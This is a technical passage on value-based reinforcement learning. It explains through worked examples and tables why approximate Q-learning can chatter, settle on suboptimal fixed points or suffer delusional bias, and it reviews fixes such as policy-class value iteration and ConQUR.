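Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, built three small tasks that produce these outcomes. An agent starts in state A and goes left or right. Left leads through B and then D to the end of the episode, and right leads through C and then E. The first move gives no reward, and there is no discounting. The function class assigns one shared value to B and E and another to C and D.

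Learning alternates between two steps. The learner fits the shared values to the true returns of the current policy, using only the states that policy visits. It then makes the policy greedy, so the agent goes left if B has the higher value and right if C does. In all three tasks, going right returns 2 and going left returns 0.

| Task | True values of B, D | True values of C, E | Learned B and C if the agent goes left | Learned B and C if the agent goes right | Result |
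|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches for ever |
| 2 | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps whichever policy it has |
| 3 | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

In the first task, an agent that goes left learns the correct values for B and D, which are 0 and 1. C shares its value with D, so going right now looks better. After the agent switches, it learns the correct values for C and E. B shares E's value of 3, so going left looks better again, and no pair of shared values stays the same through both steps. In the third task, the same sharing always makes left look better, so the learner switches to going left even if it starts with the better policy.

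In every case the learned values are exactly right in the states that the agent visits. The error is in the value of the state on the other path, which the greedy step needs for its comparison. These learners fit complete returns, so bootstrapping can't be the cause. Young and Sutton prove that replacing the returns with bootstrapped targets leaves the fixed points of all three tasks unchanged.

de Farias and van Roy (2001), in *On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration*, had already shown that alternating Bellman backups with projection need not have a fixed point. They also showed that a suitable class of randomised policies guarantees at least one. The reason is that a greedy policy jumps from one action to another when two values cross, so the fitted values jump as well and can skip the point where they would reproduce themselves. If the action probabilities change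 smoothly with the values, the fitted values also change smoothly. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then applies, which says that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves some point unchanged.

Such a fixed point may still be poor. Let ρ be the probability of going right in the first task. The fitted values are 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C, which are equal at ρ = ½. A smooth policy that is nearly greedy settles close to this point, with both values near 1.5, and earns about 1 on average instead of 2. In the third task, the values are 3ρ for B and 3ρ − 1 for C. Left looks better by 1 for every ρ, so neither a smoother policy nor a fixed training policy would help.

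Young and Sutton also ran Q-learning and two other algorithms 30 times on each task. On the third task, every run ended with the worse policy, although Q-learning at first moved towards the better one. They then trained DQNs on versions of the tasks in which no two states had the same input. A network with four hidden units learned to go right in all three, though very slowly in the third. A network with two hidden units, too few to value every state separately, settled on the worse policy in 23 of its 30 runs on the third task and kept switching between policies in the other 7. On the second task, many of its runs first approached the worse policy, but all of them eventually found the better one.

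A larger network therefore avoided the problem here. Young and Sutton point out that an Atari game takes up only 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that play it can have more than a million parameters. They expect more trouble in worlds that are too large for the agent's network to represent.

### Chattering

Gordon reported in 1996 that SARSA, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, can switch between policies indefinitely when it uses function approximation, a behavior called chattering. In 1999 Sutton listed chattering among the field's open theoretical questions, asking what one could guarantee about the policies that a chattering learner moves between.

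For SARSA with linear features, the weights at least stay bounded. While the greedy policy stays the same, the average update to the weights w has the form b − Aw, where the vector b comes from the rewards and the matrix A comes from the features and transitions. With on-policy data, the −Aw term pulls the weights towards zero, and this pull grows with the size of w. There are only finitely many greedy policies, so even the weakest pull outweighs every b once the weights are large enough. The weights can therefore circle between policies but can't grow without limit. Gordon proved this for SARSA and for the method that TD-Gammon used in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*. In *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Laroche and Tachet des Combes later worked out how fast a version of SARSA with confined weights reaches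 such a region. If the rewards are not too large, this region is much smaller than the one the weights are confined to.

These results limit the size of the values but give little information about how good the policies are. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, showed how unpredictable the policies can be. They trained a DQN variant, with a replay buffer and a target network, on a task with two states and two actions. They replaced the neural network with a linear function of two weights that could represent Q\* exactly. Three runs started from the same weights, with an initial policy close to the optimal one. One run converged to Q\*, another converged to the values of a suboptimal policy, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

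They explain this by dividing the plane of possible weights into four regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update, b − Aw, moves the weights toward a single point. If that point lies inside the region, weights that start close enough to it stay in the region. If it lies outside, the weights may cross into another region, where a different policy generates the data and the updates move the weights toward a different point.

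Chattering happens at a boundary where the updates on each side push the weights across to the other. The simplest case has one weight, w, whose update is −1 when w is above 0 and +1 otherwise. With shrinking steps, w settles at 0, although the update at 0 is not zero. Ordinary differential equations, the usual tool for analysing such algorithms, can't describe this, so Gopalan and Thoppe used differential inclusions, which allow any blend of the updates on the two sides. An equal blend of −1 and +1 is zero, so w can rest at 0.

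In their task this analysis gives four resting points:

- the weights for Q\*
- the weights for a suboptimal policy
- a point on a boundary, around which the policy keeps switching
- an unstable point, from which noise in the updates eventually dislodges the weights

The first three match the three runs. In another task, every starting point led to the worst of the four policies. Gopalan and Thoppe analysed an idealised buffer that always holds data from the current policy, whereas a real one also holds older data. They use their method to show that with a table of values, no such traps exist and learning converges to Q\*, even though the data change abruptly with the policy.

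Larger agents show similar symptoms. Thoppe and Gopalan's slides for *Does DQN Learn?* quote a 2024 study by Patterson and colleagues that observed rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every domain it tested. Some agents in a lunar landing task flew away until the episode ended. Schaul, Barreto, Quan and Ostrovski at DeepMind found that a DQN on Atari changes its greedy action in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. They named this policy churn, thought its most likely cause was the high variance of deep learning updates, and suggested that it may help the agent explore. The churn shows that a DQN's greedy policy changes substantially while its values train, but neither observation establishes that the traps of the two-state task occur in large networks.

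### Two stable solutions with Q\* in the class

In Young and Sutton's tasks the function class couldn't represent all the true values. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, removed this limitation and still found two stable solutions. Their agent minimises costs, so a value is an expected discounted cost and the greedy policy takes the action with the lowest value. There are two states, 0 and 1, two actions, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.75. The learned values are a weighted sum of two fixed tables:

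Q = w₁Q\* + w₂Q♦

Q\* holds the true optimal values, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. Q♦ holds the optimal values for a made-up task with the same transitions but different costs. The weights (0, 1) are the other solution when the agent acts greedily.

| State | Action | Cost of the move | Q\* | Q♦ | True cost of the move if the agent then follows Q♦ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
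| 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 2.92 | 8.57 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.34 | 4.41 | 5.41 | 6.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 | 3.68 |

The best policy always takes action 1, at a cost of 2.92 from state 0 and 1.92 from state 1. An agent that acts on Q♦ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, at a cost of 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1.

The value of 6.56 can be checked by hand. Action 0 in state 0 leads back to state 0 with probability 0.2164 and to state 1 with probability 0.7836, so the Bellman equation requires

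3.3346 + 0.75 × (0.2164 × 6.5603 + 0.7836 × 3.6770) = 6.5603

At least one copy of the paper prints this entry as 3.5603, which does not satisfy the equation.

The values for the two moves the agent makes are therefore the true costs of its own policy. Its average TD error on both moves is zero, and its data give it no reason to change. The mistake is in the value of action 1 in state 0, which the agent doesn't try. That action would cost 5.10 even if the agent then returned to its current policy, less than the 6.56 it incurs now. But the learned value is 8.57, so the agent avoids the action.

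The made-up task explains why Q♦ fits so well. Its costs equal the real ones for the two moves that the agent makes, but action 1 in state 0 costs 4.49 instead of 1.03. An agent that never takes this action can't tell the two tasks apart. With a table of values, trying the action once would start to correct its entry without affecting the others. Here the two moves that the agent makes determine the only two weights, and therefore also the values of the other two moves. Any update that corrects the 8.57 disturbs values that are already right, and the updates for the frequent moves push the weights back.

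Occasional exploration hardly changes this. When one move in a thousand was chosen at random, the bad solution moved only from (0, 1) to about (0.008, 0.994). Mehta and Meyn proved that both solutions are stable under such exploration, so a learner that starts near either one moves towards it on average.

Mehta and Meyn then ran Q-learning 500 times from the weights (0.5, 0.6), with 5,000 steps per run. At these weights the learned costs of the two actions in state 0 are 6.40 and 6.60, so early noise can decide which action the agent comes to prefer. About half the runs approached Q\* and the rest approached the bad solution. The researchers had picked the starting point to give an even split, so the proportion does not indicate how often a typical learner fails. They recommend training several times, estimating each resulting policy's performance, and keeping the best one. Comparing the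 policies works because their actual costs differ, even though the TD errors on the moves each agent makes are small at both solutions.

Minimising the Bellman error does not remove the problem. In the same task, the error has two local minima when the agent explores in this way, and runs from the same starting point can end in either.

### Training with random actions

When actions are chosen completely at random, Q-learning in this task reaches Q\* from every starting point. A random agent takes action 1 in state 0 about a quarter of the time. At the bad solution, the average target for that action is 5.10 and the estimate is 8.57, so its TD error is −3.47. The average update is no longer zero, and it lowers the weight on Q♦. This explains why the bad solution disappears, but not why no other one replaces it. Mehta and Meyn say that no theory yet explains why random training succeeds here.

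Random training breaks the link from the values to the data, but it also makes learning off-policy. One state is enough to show the danger. Suppose both actions earn a reward of 1 and return to the same state, with γ = 0.9, so each is worth 10. The function class values them at w and 3w. If training updates both equally often and w is positive, the target for both is 1 + 0.9 × 3w, and the average update is proportional to

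½ [ (1 + 2.7w − w) + 3(1 + 2.7w − 3w) ] = 2 + 0.4w

This is always positive. For negative w, the maximum picks the action valued at w, and the average update becomes 2 − 3.2w, also positive. So the projected equation has no solution, and w grows forever.

If every reward is −1 instead, there are two solutions, w = −0.625 and w = 5. The first is stable, but it gives the actions values of −0.625 and −1.875 when the true value of both is −10. The second is unstable, and w grows without limit if it starts above 5.

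An agent that acts greedily avoids both failures. With rewards of 1 and a positive w, it keeps taking the action valued at 3w, and each update moves 3w towards 1 + 0.9 × 3w. w settles at 3.33, where the chosen action has its correct value of 10. The other action is valued at 3.33, which is wrong but doesn't change what the agent does.

Mehta and Meyn's one-weight example has the same structure, with a continuous state and a fixed policy that picks each of two actions half the time. One action carries an extra penalty. The example has two solutions when the penalty is 10 and none when it is −10. So a fixed random policy can provide data that a greedy agent lacks, but it can also update an overvalued action too rarely to bring its value down while the targets keep using that value.

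### What keeps the weights bounded or makes the solution unique

Exploration that depends on the values can guarantee boundedness. The tamed Gibbs policy in Mehta and Meyn's work gives each action a probability proportional to

exp( −κQ(x, u) / √(1 + ‖w‖²) )

where x is the state, u is the action, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and κ sets how strongly the agent prefers low costs. A small share ε of its moves come from a fixed random rule instead. Without the division, large weights would make the policy almost deterministic and very sensitive to small changes. With it, doubling weights that are already large barely affects the policy.

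If ε is small enough, κ is large enough, and the features vary sufficiently under random play, the weights of Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed bound wherever they start, and the projected equation has at least one solution. The weights are pulled inward as in SARSA, because a nearly greedy agent mostly takes the actions that its targets use. With a single weight, learning also converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights it might circle forever, and with more it could behave in more complicated ways. The task with two stable solutions meets these conditions, so they don't guarantee a unique solution.

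Results that give a unique solution usually assume that the training data is fixed. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, require the features of the actions in the data to outweigh the features of the greedy actions, for every possible greedy policy, by a margin that grows with γ. If all the features have the same length, this is possible only when γ is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), whereas a DQN uses 0.99. They say the condition will "seldom be met in practice". It is also stricter than necessary, since random training in the task with Q\* and Q♦ violates it but still converges.

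The joint spectral radius test from the theorems on target networks also applies to ordinary Q-learning. Lee and Lim prove that if a task passes the test, the projected equation has exactly one solution and the average updates converge to it exponentially fast. The test covers the maximum in the target, but it assumes that each state-action pair's share of updates stays constant, so it does not cover an agent whose changing values alter its own data.

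The choice of function class can also guarantee uniqueness. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) builds on Gordon's averagers. One averaging step compresses the backed-up values, and another reconstructs values for every state and action. Neither step can increase the maximum difference between two functions, so the backup still shrinks that difference by a factor of γ, as it does in a table. This gives a unique solution that approximates Q\* as closely as the averaging allows. The method learns from a single stream of data, again generated by a fixed policy. One application trains only the last layer of a network and keeps the earlier layers frozen. The guarantee does not cover an ordinary DQN, which trains all of its layers.

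Even a unique solution may not give a good policy. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) gives an example in which Q-learning converges to a solution whose greedy policy is suboptimal. In another example, exploring more creates a solution with an optimal policy, but Q-learning can't converge to it.

### When the reward itself depends on the policy

So far the policy has changed the data and the targets, while each move's expected reward has stayed the same. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks where the expected reward also depends on the policy. In one example, a self-driving car can drive carefully or aggressively. If it chose at random each day, other drivers would treat it the same either way, and careful driving might score better. Once drivers learn that such cars are always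 careful, they may cut in front of them more often, and careful driving then earns less.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take one closed box or take both the closed box and an open one that contains a known sum. Someone who can predict the agent's policy has filled the closed box only if they expect the agent to leave the open one. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, let p be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. The expected rewards are

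one box: 10p

both boxes: 5 + 10p

For any p, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so a learner that raises the probability of the better-valued action moves towards p = 0. There it earns 5, and its learned values, 0 for one box and 5 for both, are correct for its policy. An agent that always took one box would earn 10, but its accurate values would be 10 for one box and 15 for both, so a greedy learner would switch to taking both.

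Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learner's values become accurate and its policy becomes greedy in the limit and converges, then the final policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable.

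A task can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent who uses the same policy. Both earn 2 if they both choose action a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable because it makes the two actions equally good, but it earns only 2/3 on average. As in Young and Sutton's second task, an agent that always chooses b has accurate values and, judging by them, no reason to change.

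If the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Surviving earns 10. The only ratifiable policy picks each city half the time, and it is also the best policy. An ε-greedy agent favours one city at any given time, which lowers that city's value, so its policy never converges. Softmax agents, whose action probabilities change smoothly with the values, can mix evenly, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action task in which they also fail to converge. Its only ratifiable policy mixes the actions equally, and learning pushes the agent away from that mixture whenever it gets close.

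Value-based learners don't always fail in such settings. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some learn to play each move with equal probability, which is optimal. Bell and colleagues expect most real tasks to be like this only in part. For example, most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions and not to its policy.

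## Delusional bias, or backing up values that no available policy can earn

A Q-learning target uses the highest-valued action in the next state, and the learner picks that action separately for every transition. This causes no problem with a table of values, because the agent's action in one state does not limit its actions in others. In a function class with shared weights, the choices constrain each other. Weights that favour an action in one state may rule out a particular action in another, so a learned value can depend on a sequence of actions that the agent cannot carry out.

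A small task shows the effect without function approximation. An agent makes two moves, each left or right, and a rule allows it only two policies, always left or always right. Going left first earns 0.9, after which left earns 1 and right earns 1.2. Going right first earns 1, after which either move earns 1. With no discounting, tabular Q-learning assigns a value of 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 to going left first and 2 to going right first. An agent that picks its policy by these values goes left and then has to go left again, so it earns 1.9 instead of the 2 it would have earned by always going right.

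*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) named this error delusional bias, which it defines as occurring whenever a backed-up value derives from action choices that no policy in the available class can make together. For a DQN, that class is the greedy policies of all the value functions the network can express.

Delusional bias is separate from approximation error, the failure of a function class to represent the true values. The 2.1 is exactly the Q\* value, since an unrestricted agent would earn it. The task is also deterministic, so there is no noise to cause overestimation. Lu and colleagues worked out the solutions of double Q-learning on a version of this task and found none beyond those of ordinary Q-learning. Delusional bias can also be confused with the "delusion box" of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, an imagined device that lets an agent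 alter its own observations. An agent with delusional bias observes every state and reward correctly.

### Four states and two weights

Lu and colleagues' main example has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄, and no discounting. Every episode starts in s₁, and in each state the agent can advance or leave. Advancing takes the agent to the next state, except from s₄, where it ends the episode with a reward of 2. Leaving s₁ earns 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but with probability 0.1 it takes the agent to s₄. Leaving any other state ends the episode with no reward. The learned values depend on two weights, θ₁ and θ₂.

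| State | Learned value of leaving | Learned value of advancing | The agent advances if |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ | 0.8θ₁ > θ₂ |
| s₂ | 0 | 0.8θ₁ | θ₁ > 0 |
| s₃ | 0 | −θ₁ | θ₁ < 0 |
| s₄ | θ₂ | −θ₁ | −θ₁ > θ₂ |

An agent that always advanced would earn 2. But advancing from s₂ requires a positive θ₁ and advancing from s₃ requires a negative one, so the class cannot express that policy. The best policy it can express, which the weights (−2, 0.5) produce, leaves s₁ and advances if the agent lands in s₄. This policy earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

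Lu and colleagues ran Q-learning on data from an agent that picks each of its two actions half the time, regardless of their values, so the values do not influence the data. Learning settles near θ = (−0.235, 0.279). At these weights, an agent that always takes its highest-valued action leaves both s₁ and s₄, and it earns 0.3.

The problem starts with the transition from s₂ to s₃. Its target is the highest value in s₃, which is 0.235 for advancing. The estimate for advancing from s₂ is −0.188, so the update raises θ₁. But the value of advancing from s₃ is −θ₁, so raising θ₁ by 0.01 lowers the target by 0.01 while raising the estimate by 0.008. If the learner trained on this transition alone, the estimate and the target would meet at θ₁ = 0, where advancing from s₃ no longer has a higher estimated value than leaving. Other updates, mainly those for the reward at s₄, lower θ₁ again, and the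 weight settles at a compromise.

This compromise harms the choice at s₄, because −θ₁ is also the value of advancing from there. Lu and colleagues tested this by changing one target. A policy that advances from s₂ has to leave s₃, so the consistent target for advancing from s₂ is the value of leaving s₃, which is 0. The table compares the results.

| | Ordinary Q-learning | Consistent target at s₂ | Best weights |
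|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | −0.235 | −0.308 | −2 |
| θ₂ | 0.279 | 0.282 | 0.5 |
| Learned value of leaving s₄ | 0.279 | 0.282 | 0.5 |
| Learned value of advancing from s₄ | 0.235 | 0.308 | 2 |
| Return of the agent | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One consistent target is enough to make the agent advance from s₄, but the values are still inaccurate. The learned value of the first move is 0.282, while the agent earns 0.5.

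How much the bias matters depends on the rewards. Repeating the calculation with other rewards at s₄ shows that ordinary Q-learning also finds the best policy once that reward exceeds about 2.45. The consistent target lowers this threshold to about 1.81. Between these two values, the agent fails because the target is inconsistent. Below 1.81, the function class fits poorly enough to mislead the agent even with the consistent target. Lu and colleagues also discuss a version in which both rewards are 1, and there the consistent target does not lead this randomly exploring agent to the best policy.

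The order of training can make the error much larger. Suppose the learner fits the transitions from s₄ exactly, then those from s₃, s₂ and s₁. The first two fits give θ₁ = −2, so advancing from s₃ has its correct value of 2. Fitting s₂ to that target changes θ₁ to 2.5, and advancing from s₁ then also gets a value of 2. The agent now advances from s₁ and s₂. In s₃, advancing has a value of −2.5, so the agent leaves. It earns nothing, the lowest return the task allows, even though its value of 2 for advancing from s₁ matches Q\* exactly.

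### Divergence and cycling

Inconsistent targets can also prevent learning from converging. Lu and colleagues describe a two-state task in which the agent can stay or switch, and every reward is 0. A single weight θ determines all four action values. Apart from a common scale factor, they are as follows.

| State | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| First | Just above θ | θ |
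| Second | 3θ | θ |

If θ is positive, the greedy policy stays in both states, and if θ is negative, it switches in both, so no policy in the class switches from the first state to the second and then stays there. Q-learning nevertheless backs up the value of that plan. With γ = 0.99 and a positive θ, the target for switching from the first state is 0.99 × 3θ, so the TD error is 1.97θ. The errors for the other three state-action pairs are slightly negative. An agent that takes the non-greedy action one time in ten makes the large positive update often enough for θ to grow without limit, although every true value is 0. At this exploration rate, θ grows this way whenever γ exceeds about 0.979.

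A consistent target would value the second state at θ, the estimate for switching back. All four errors would then be slightly negative, and θ would shrink to its correct value of 0. Other kinds of divergence can occur without this inconsistency, as in the earlier example with values w and 2w, which involves no choice of actions.

Cycling requires a learning rate that stays above some minimum. In one example, the rate is 0.25 and the agent passes through two states in a row. One action in each state has a learned value of 0. The other action has a value of 2θ in the first state, where it leads to the second state, and −2θ in the second, where it earns a reward of 2. The other action can't have the higher value in both states, whatever the weight θ is. If the agent takes it in both states in one episode, starting from θ = −1, the first update sets θ to 1 and the second sets it back to −1,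 so every such episode repeats the cycle. If the learning rate shrank towards zero, the jumps would shrink too.

### The discounting paradox

In the task with two moves, an agent trained with γ = 0 earns a higher undiscounted total than one trained with γ = 1. With γ = 0, the table contains only immediate rewards, so going right first has a value of 1 and going left first has a value of 0.9. The agent then always goes right and earns 2 in total, whereas training with γ = 1 leads to a total of 1.9. Lu and colleagues call this the discounting paradox. An agent can do better over a long horizon after training on a short one, because the short horizon leaves out future values that the agent cannot earn.

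In their version, a linear function with three weights replaces the table, and its features allow only the same two policies. With γ = 1, Q-learning settles on always going left, and with γ = 0 on always going right. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to delusional bias, but their features also contribute. The features force the values of the three states to be equally spaced, with the start highest and the state reached by going right lowest. The true values are about 2 for the start and 1 for each of the others, so equally spaced values cannot match them. At γ = 1, always going left is still the only solution after both inconsistent targets at the start are replaced with consistent ones.

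The loss can be large. In a longer task, with the same form of linear function but new state features, Lu and colleagues increase one reward parameter until the far-sighted agent's return approaches 0, while the short-sighted agent earns 3. Training with a longer horizon can also give better results on a short-sighted measure.

They looked for the paradox in DQNs on four Atari games, training with nine discount factors whose horizons, 1/(1 − γ), ran from 20 to 100 steps. No game showed the match between the best training discount factor and the evaluation discount factor that would occur if each agent did best on the horizon it trained for. In *Seaquest*, the two smallest discount factors gave the best policies over a range of evaluation horizons. In *Space Invaders*, an agent trained with γ = 0.9667 had a total score about 30% higher than one trained with γ = 0.9889.

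These results are compatible with delusional bias but don't show that it is the cause, because a smaller γ also reduces the weight of every other error in the bootstrapped part of the target. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, found that the discount factor significantly affects overestimation in random environments that require neural networks. An agent with a shorter horizon might therefore score better simply because it overestimates less.

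### Keeping a record of what each value assumes

To fix delusional bias, Lu and colleagues propose storing the action choices that each value depends on. They represent these choices as an information set, which is the set of all weights whose greedy policy makes those choices. A state-action pair can have several values, each with its own information set.

Policy-class value iteration applies this idea when the transition probabilities are known and the values are in a table. The function class then serves only to say which policies are available. The method works as follows:

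1. Give every state-action pair a value of 0 with no conditions attached.
2. For a pair (s, a), back up every value stored at the next state, along with its conditions, instead of only the highest. If the move can lead to several states, combine their values wherever the conditions are compatible.
3. Add the condition that the policy takes a in s.
4. Check whether any weights in the class meet all the conditions, and delete the value if none do.
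5. Repeat until nothing changes, then take the highest value at the start state and find weights that meet its conditions.

Lu and colleagues call the procedure for this check Witness. It returns suitable weights if they exist. For a linear function, it solves a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly.

In the four-state example, the method can work backwards from s₄.

| State | Choices on which the value depends | Value | Result of the check |
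|---|---|---|---|
| s₄ | Advance | 2 | Keep |
| s₄ | Leave | 0 | Keep |
| s₃ | Advance, then advance from s₄ | 2 | Keep |
| s₃ | Advance, then leave s₄ | 0 | Keep |
| s₃ | Leave | 0 | Keep |
| s₂ | Advance, then advance from s₃ and s₄ | 2 | Delete |
| s₂ | Advance, then advance from s₃ and leave s₄ | 0 | Delete |
| s₂ | Advance, then leave s₃ | 0 | Keep |
| s₂ | Leave | 0 | Keep |
| s₁ | Advance, then leave s₂ | 0 | Keep |
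| s₁ | Advance, then advance from s₂ and leave s₃ | 0 | Keep |
| s₁ | Leave, and leave s₄ if the agent lands there | 0.3 | Keep |
| s₁ | Leave, and advance from s₄ if the agent lands there | 0.5 | Keep |

At s₂, the check finds that advancing there requires θ₁ > 0 and advancing from s₃ requires θ₁ < 0, so the method discards the value of 2 before it reaches s₁. It still has the value for leaving s₃ to use instead, which ordinary value iteration would have discarded when it took the maximum at s₃. The highest remaining value at the start state is 0.5, and Witness can return weights such as (−2, 0.5).

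Lu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges. After convergence, for any weights in the class, the table contains the exact return of the greedy policy those weights produce. The final policy is the best in the class, and its learned value equals its actual return.

The amount of computation depends on how many different policies the class can express. Lu and colleagues bound this number using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Here, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of questions of the form "does this action have a higher value than that one in this state?" to which the class can give every combination of yes and no answers. For linear functions, it equals the number of features.

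With two features, two actions and n states, the class can express at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 greedy policies. For the four states, the limit is 11, and the class actually expresses 8 of the 16 conceivable policies. For 100 states, the limit is 5,051 out of about 10³⁰. In general, the number of expressible policies grows no faster than a power of the number of states, with the VC dimension as the exponent. If that dimension is finite, the method therefore finishes in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in the time for one Witness check. The exponent can still be large, and with 20 features the limit for 100 states is above 10²⁰.

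Lu and colleagues show that the check is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The VC dimension also grows at least with the size of ordinary architectures.

Policy-class Q-learning, a version that learns from samples, has the same guarantees under the usual conditions on data and learning rates. In a variant for the four-state example, each of the eight available policies has its own pair of weights, and each pair trains only on transitions that its policy can use. Because the best pair no longer has to fit targets from moves its policy would never make, it converges to about (−2, 0.5), which gives correct values as well as the correct policy.

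Lu and colleagues compared their methods with classical ones on small grids where the agent starts in one corner and earns the largest reward, 10, in the opposite corner. The values were linear functions of randomly drawn features, four for a 4 × 4 grid and five for a 5 × 5 grid. The classical methods produced policies with zero return in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger one. Policy-class value iteration came close to the best possible return. Random features give unrelated moves similar values and related moves different ones, so they make a harder test than features designed for the task would.

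Consistent values often have a larger Bellman error than ordinary ones, because the method excludes some of the targets that values must match to make that error small. A learner that chose between the two by Bellman error would therefore tend to choose the delusional values.

### A penalty that a deep network can use

A DQN can't keep a separate set of values for every policy it might express, so *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exact check with a penalty and the complete record with a limited search. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, who wrote the 2018 paper, also worked on *ConQUR*.

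For each training target, ConQUR remembers the action σ that the target assumed in the next state s′. The penalty for that state is

Σₐ max( 0, Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, σ) )

summed over all actions a. It is zero as long as σ has the highest value in s′. If training raises other actions above σ, the penalty grows with the difference. The loss is the usual squared TD error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how strongly the network must keep to the choices behind its earlier targets.

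ConQUR's penalty addresses only part of the original problem. In the four-state example, the targets at the inferior solution use the values of leaving s₂, advancing from s₃ and leaving s₄. The weights (−0.235, 0.279) give these actions the highest values, so the penalty is zero. The conflict is between advancing from s₂, the action whose value the learner is updating, and advancing from s₃, the action used in its target. Lu and colleagues also required these two actions to be compatible, but the penalty compares only the actions chosen in next states.

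Those choices can conflict when the network making them changes between updates. In a standard DQN, all targets between two refreshes of the target network take their actions from that same older network, so a single policy can make all the choices. Su and colleagues point out that Double DQN chooses actions with the current network, which changes at every step, so its targets can be much less consistent.

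They first added the penalty alone to DQN and Double DQN on 19 Atari games. They raised λ gradually from zero, because early targets rest on poor estimates and a strong penalty would hold the network to them. With λ fixed at 0.5, the penalised version of each algorithm beat its baseline on 11 of the 19 games. With the best of five settings for each game, DQN improved on 15 games and Double DQN on 17. (The paper's text counts one loss fewer for DQN than its table does.) Picking the best setting after seeing the scores favours the penalised versions, so the result for λ = 0.5 is fairer, and 11 out of 19 is weak evidence that the penalty helps. Some gains and losses were large. DQN's score rose from 5,533 to 10,520 on *Zaxxon*, while Double DQN's fell from 12,063 to 7,970 on *Seaquest*.

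The full method adds a search, which starts from a DQN trained on 200 million frames. It freezes every layer except the last and trains 16 copies of that layer on 4 million more frames. Each copy, or node, has its own record of assumed actions. Every tenth round, the four best nodes each produce four new ones. The targets for these new nodes use randomly drawn next actions, with higher-valued actions more likely, so that the nodes' records reflect different policies. In other rounds, most targets use the ordinary maximum, and the penalty keeps each node's values close to consistent with its record. Su and colleagues rank nodes by their loss, including the penalty, and keep older nodes in a pool so the search can return to them.

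Across 59 Atari games, this improved the average score by 189% over the original DQN. Most of that gain does not depend on consistency. Su and colleagues also trained 16 copies of the last layer in the same way but without the penalty, and these improved a great deal too. On *Elevator Action* the original DQN scored 0, ConQUR 24.7 and the copies without the penalty 28.7. Compared with this stronger baseline, the results were:

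| Difference in score | Games |
|---|---|
| ConQUR better by at least 10% | 16 |
| ConQUR better by 1% to 10% | 19 |
| Within 1% | 16 |
| ConQUR worse by more than 1% | 8 |

The average improvement over the baseline was 24.5% with 16 nodes and 19.6% with 8. On *Wizard of Wor*, ConQUR scored 8,155, compared with 4,782 for the copies without the penalty and 2,012 for the original DQN. The best penalty strength varied by game. On *Alien*, raising λ from 1 to 10 improved results, but raising it further made them worse. On *Atlantis*, a stronger penalty was always worse.

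The margin over the baseline is an uncertain measure of delusional bias. Su and colleagues argue that, because the earlier layers were frozen, better scores are direct evidence of the bias in the original agents. Freezing those layers does show that the last layer of a trained DQN was far from the best available for its features. But the copies without the penalty show this too, and a last layer can be poor for other reasons, such as learning that stops at one of several fixed points. The penalty also discourages the network from changing its highest-valued action, and the resulting steadier policy could raise scores even if no target were inconsistent.

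### Whether larger networks remove the bias

Lu and colleagues claim that more expressive function classes, more data and more computation do not solve the problem. Their argument uses the VC dimension again. If a class has VC dimension d, then for any d + 1 choices there is at least one combination that the class cannot express. A network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most the order of WL log W, which is finite for any fixed architecture, so every DQN has combinations of choices that it cannot express.

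Q-learning doesn't necessarily use such combinations. The bias arises only if the maximum picks an impossible combination along a path that the agent could follow, and it changes behaviour only if the error alters which action ranks highest. For a network with more than a million weights, the combination that the theorem guarantees might involve more than a million states, most of which the agent never visits together. A network that can express Q\* can also express an optimal policy, so all the choices that this policy makes are possible together. On this view, a large enough network still has the bias in principle, but the bias may never affect its behaviour.

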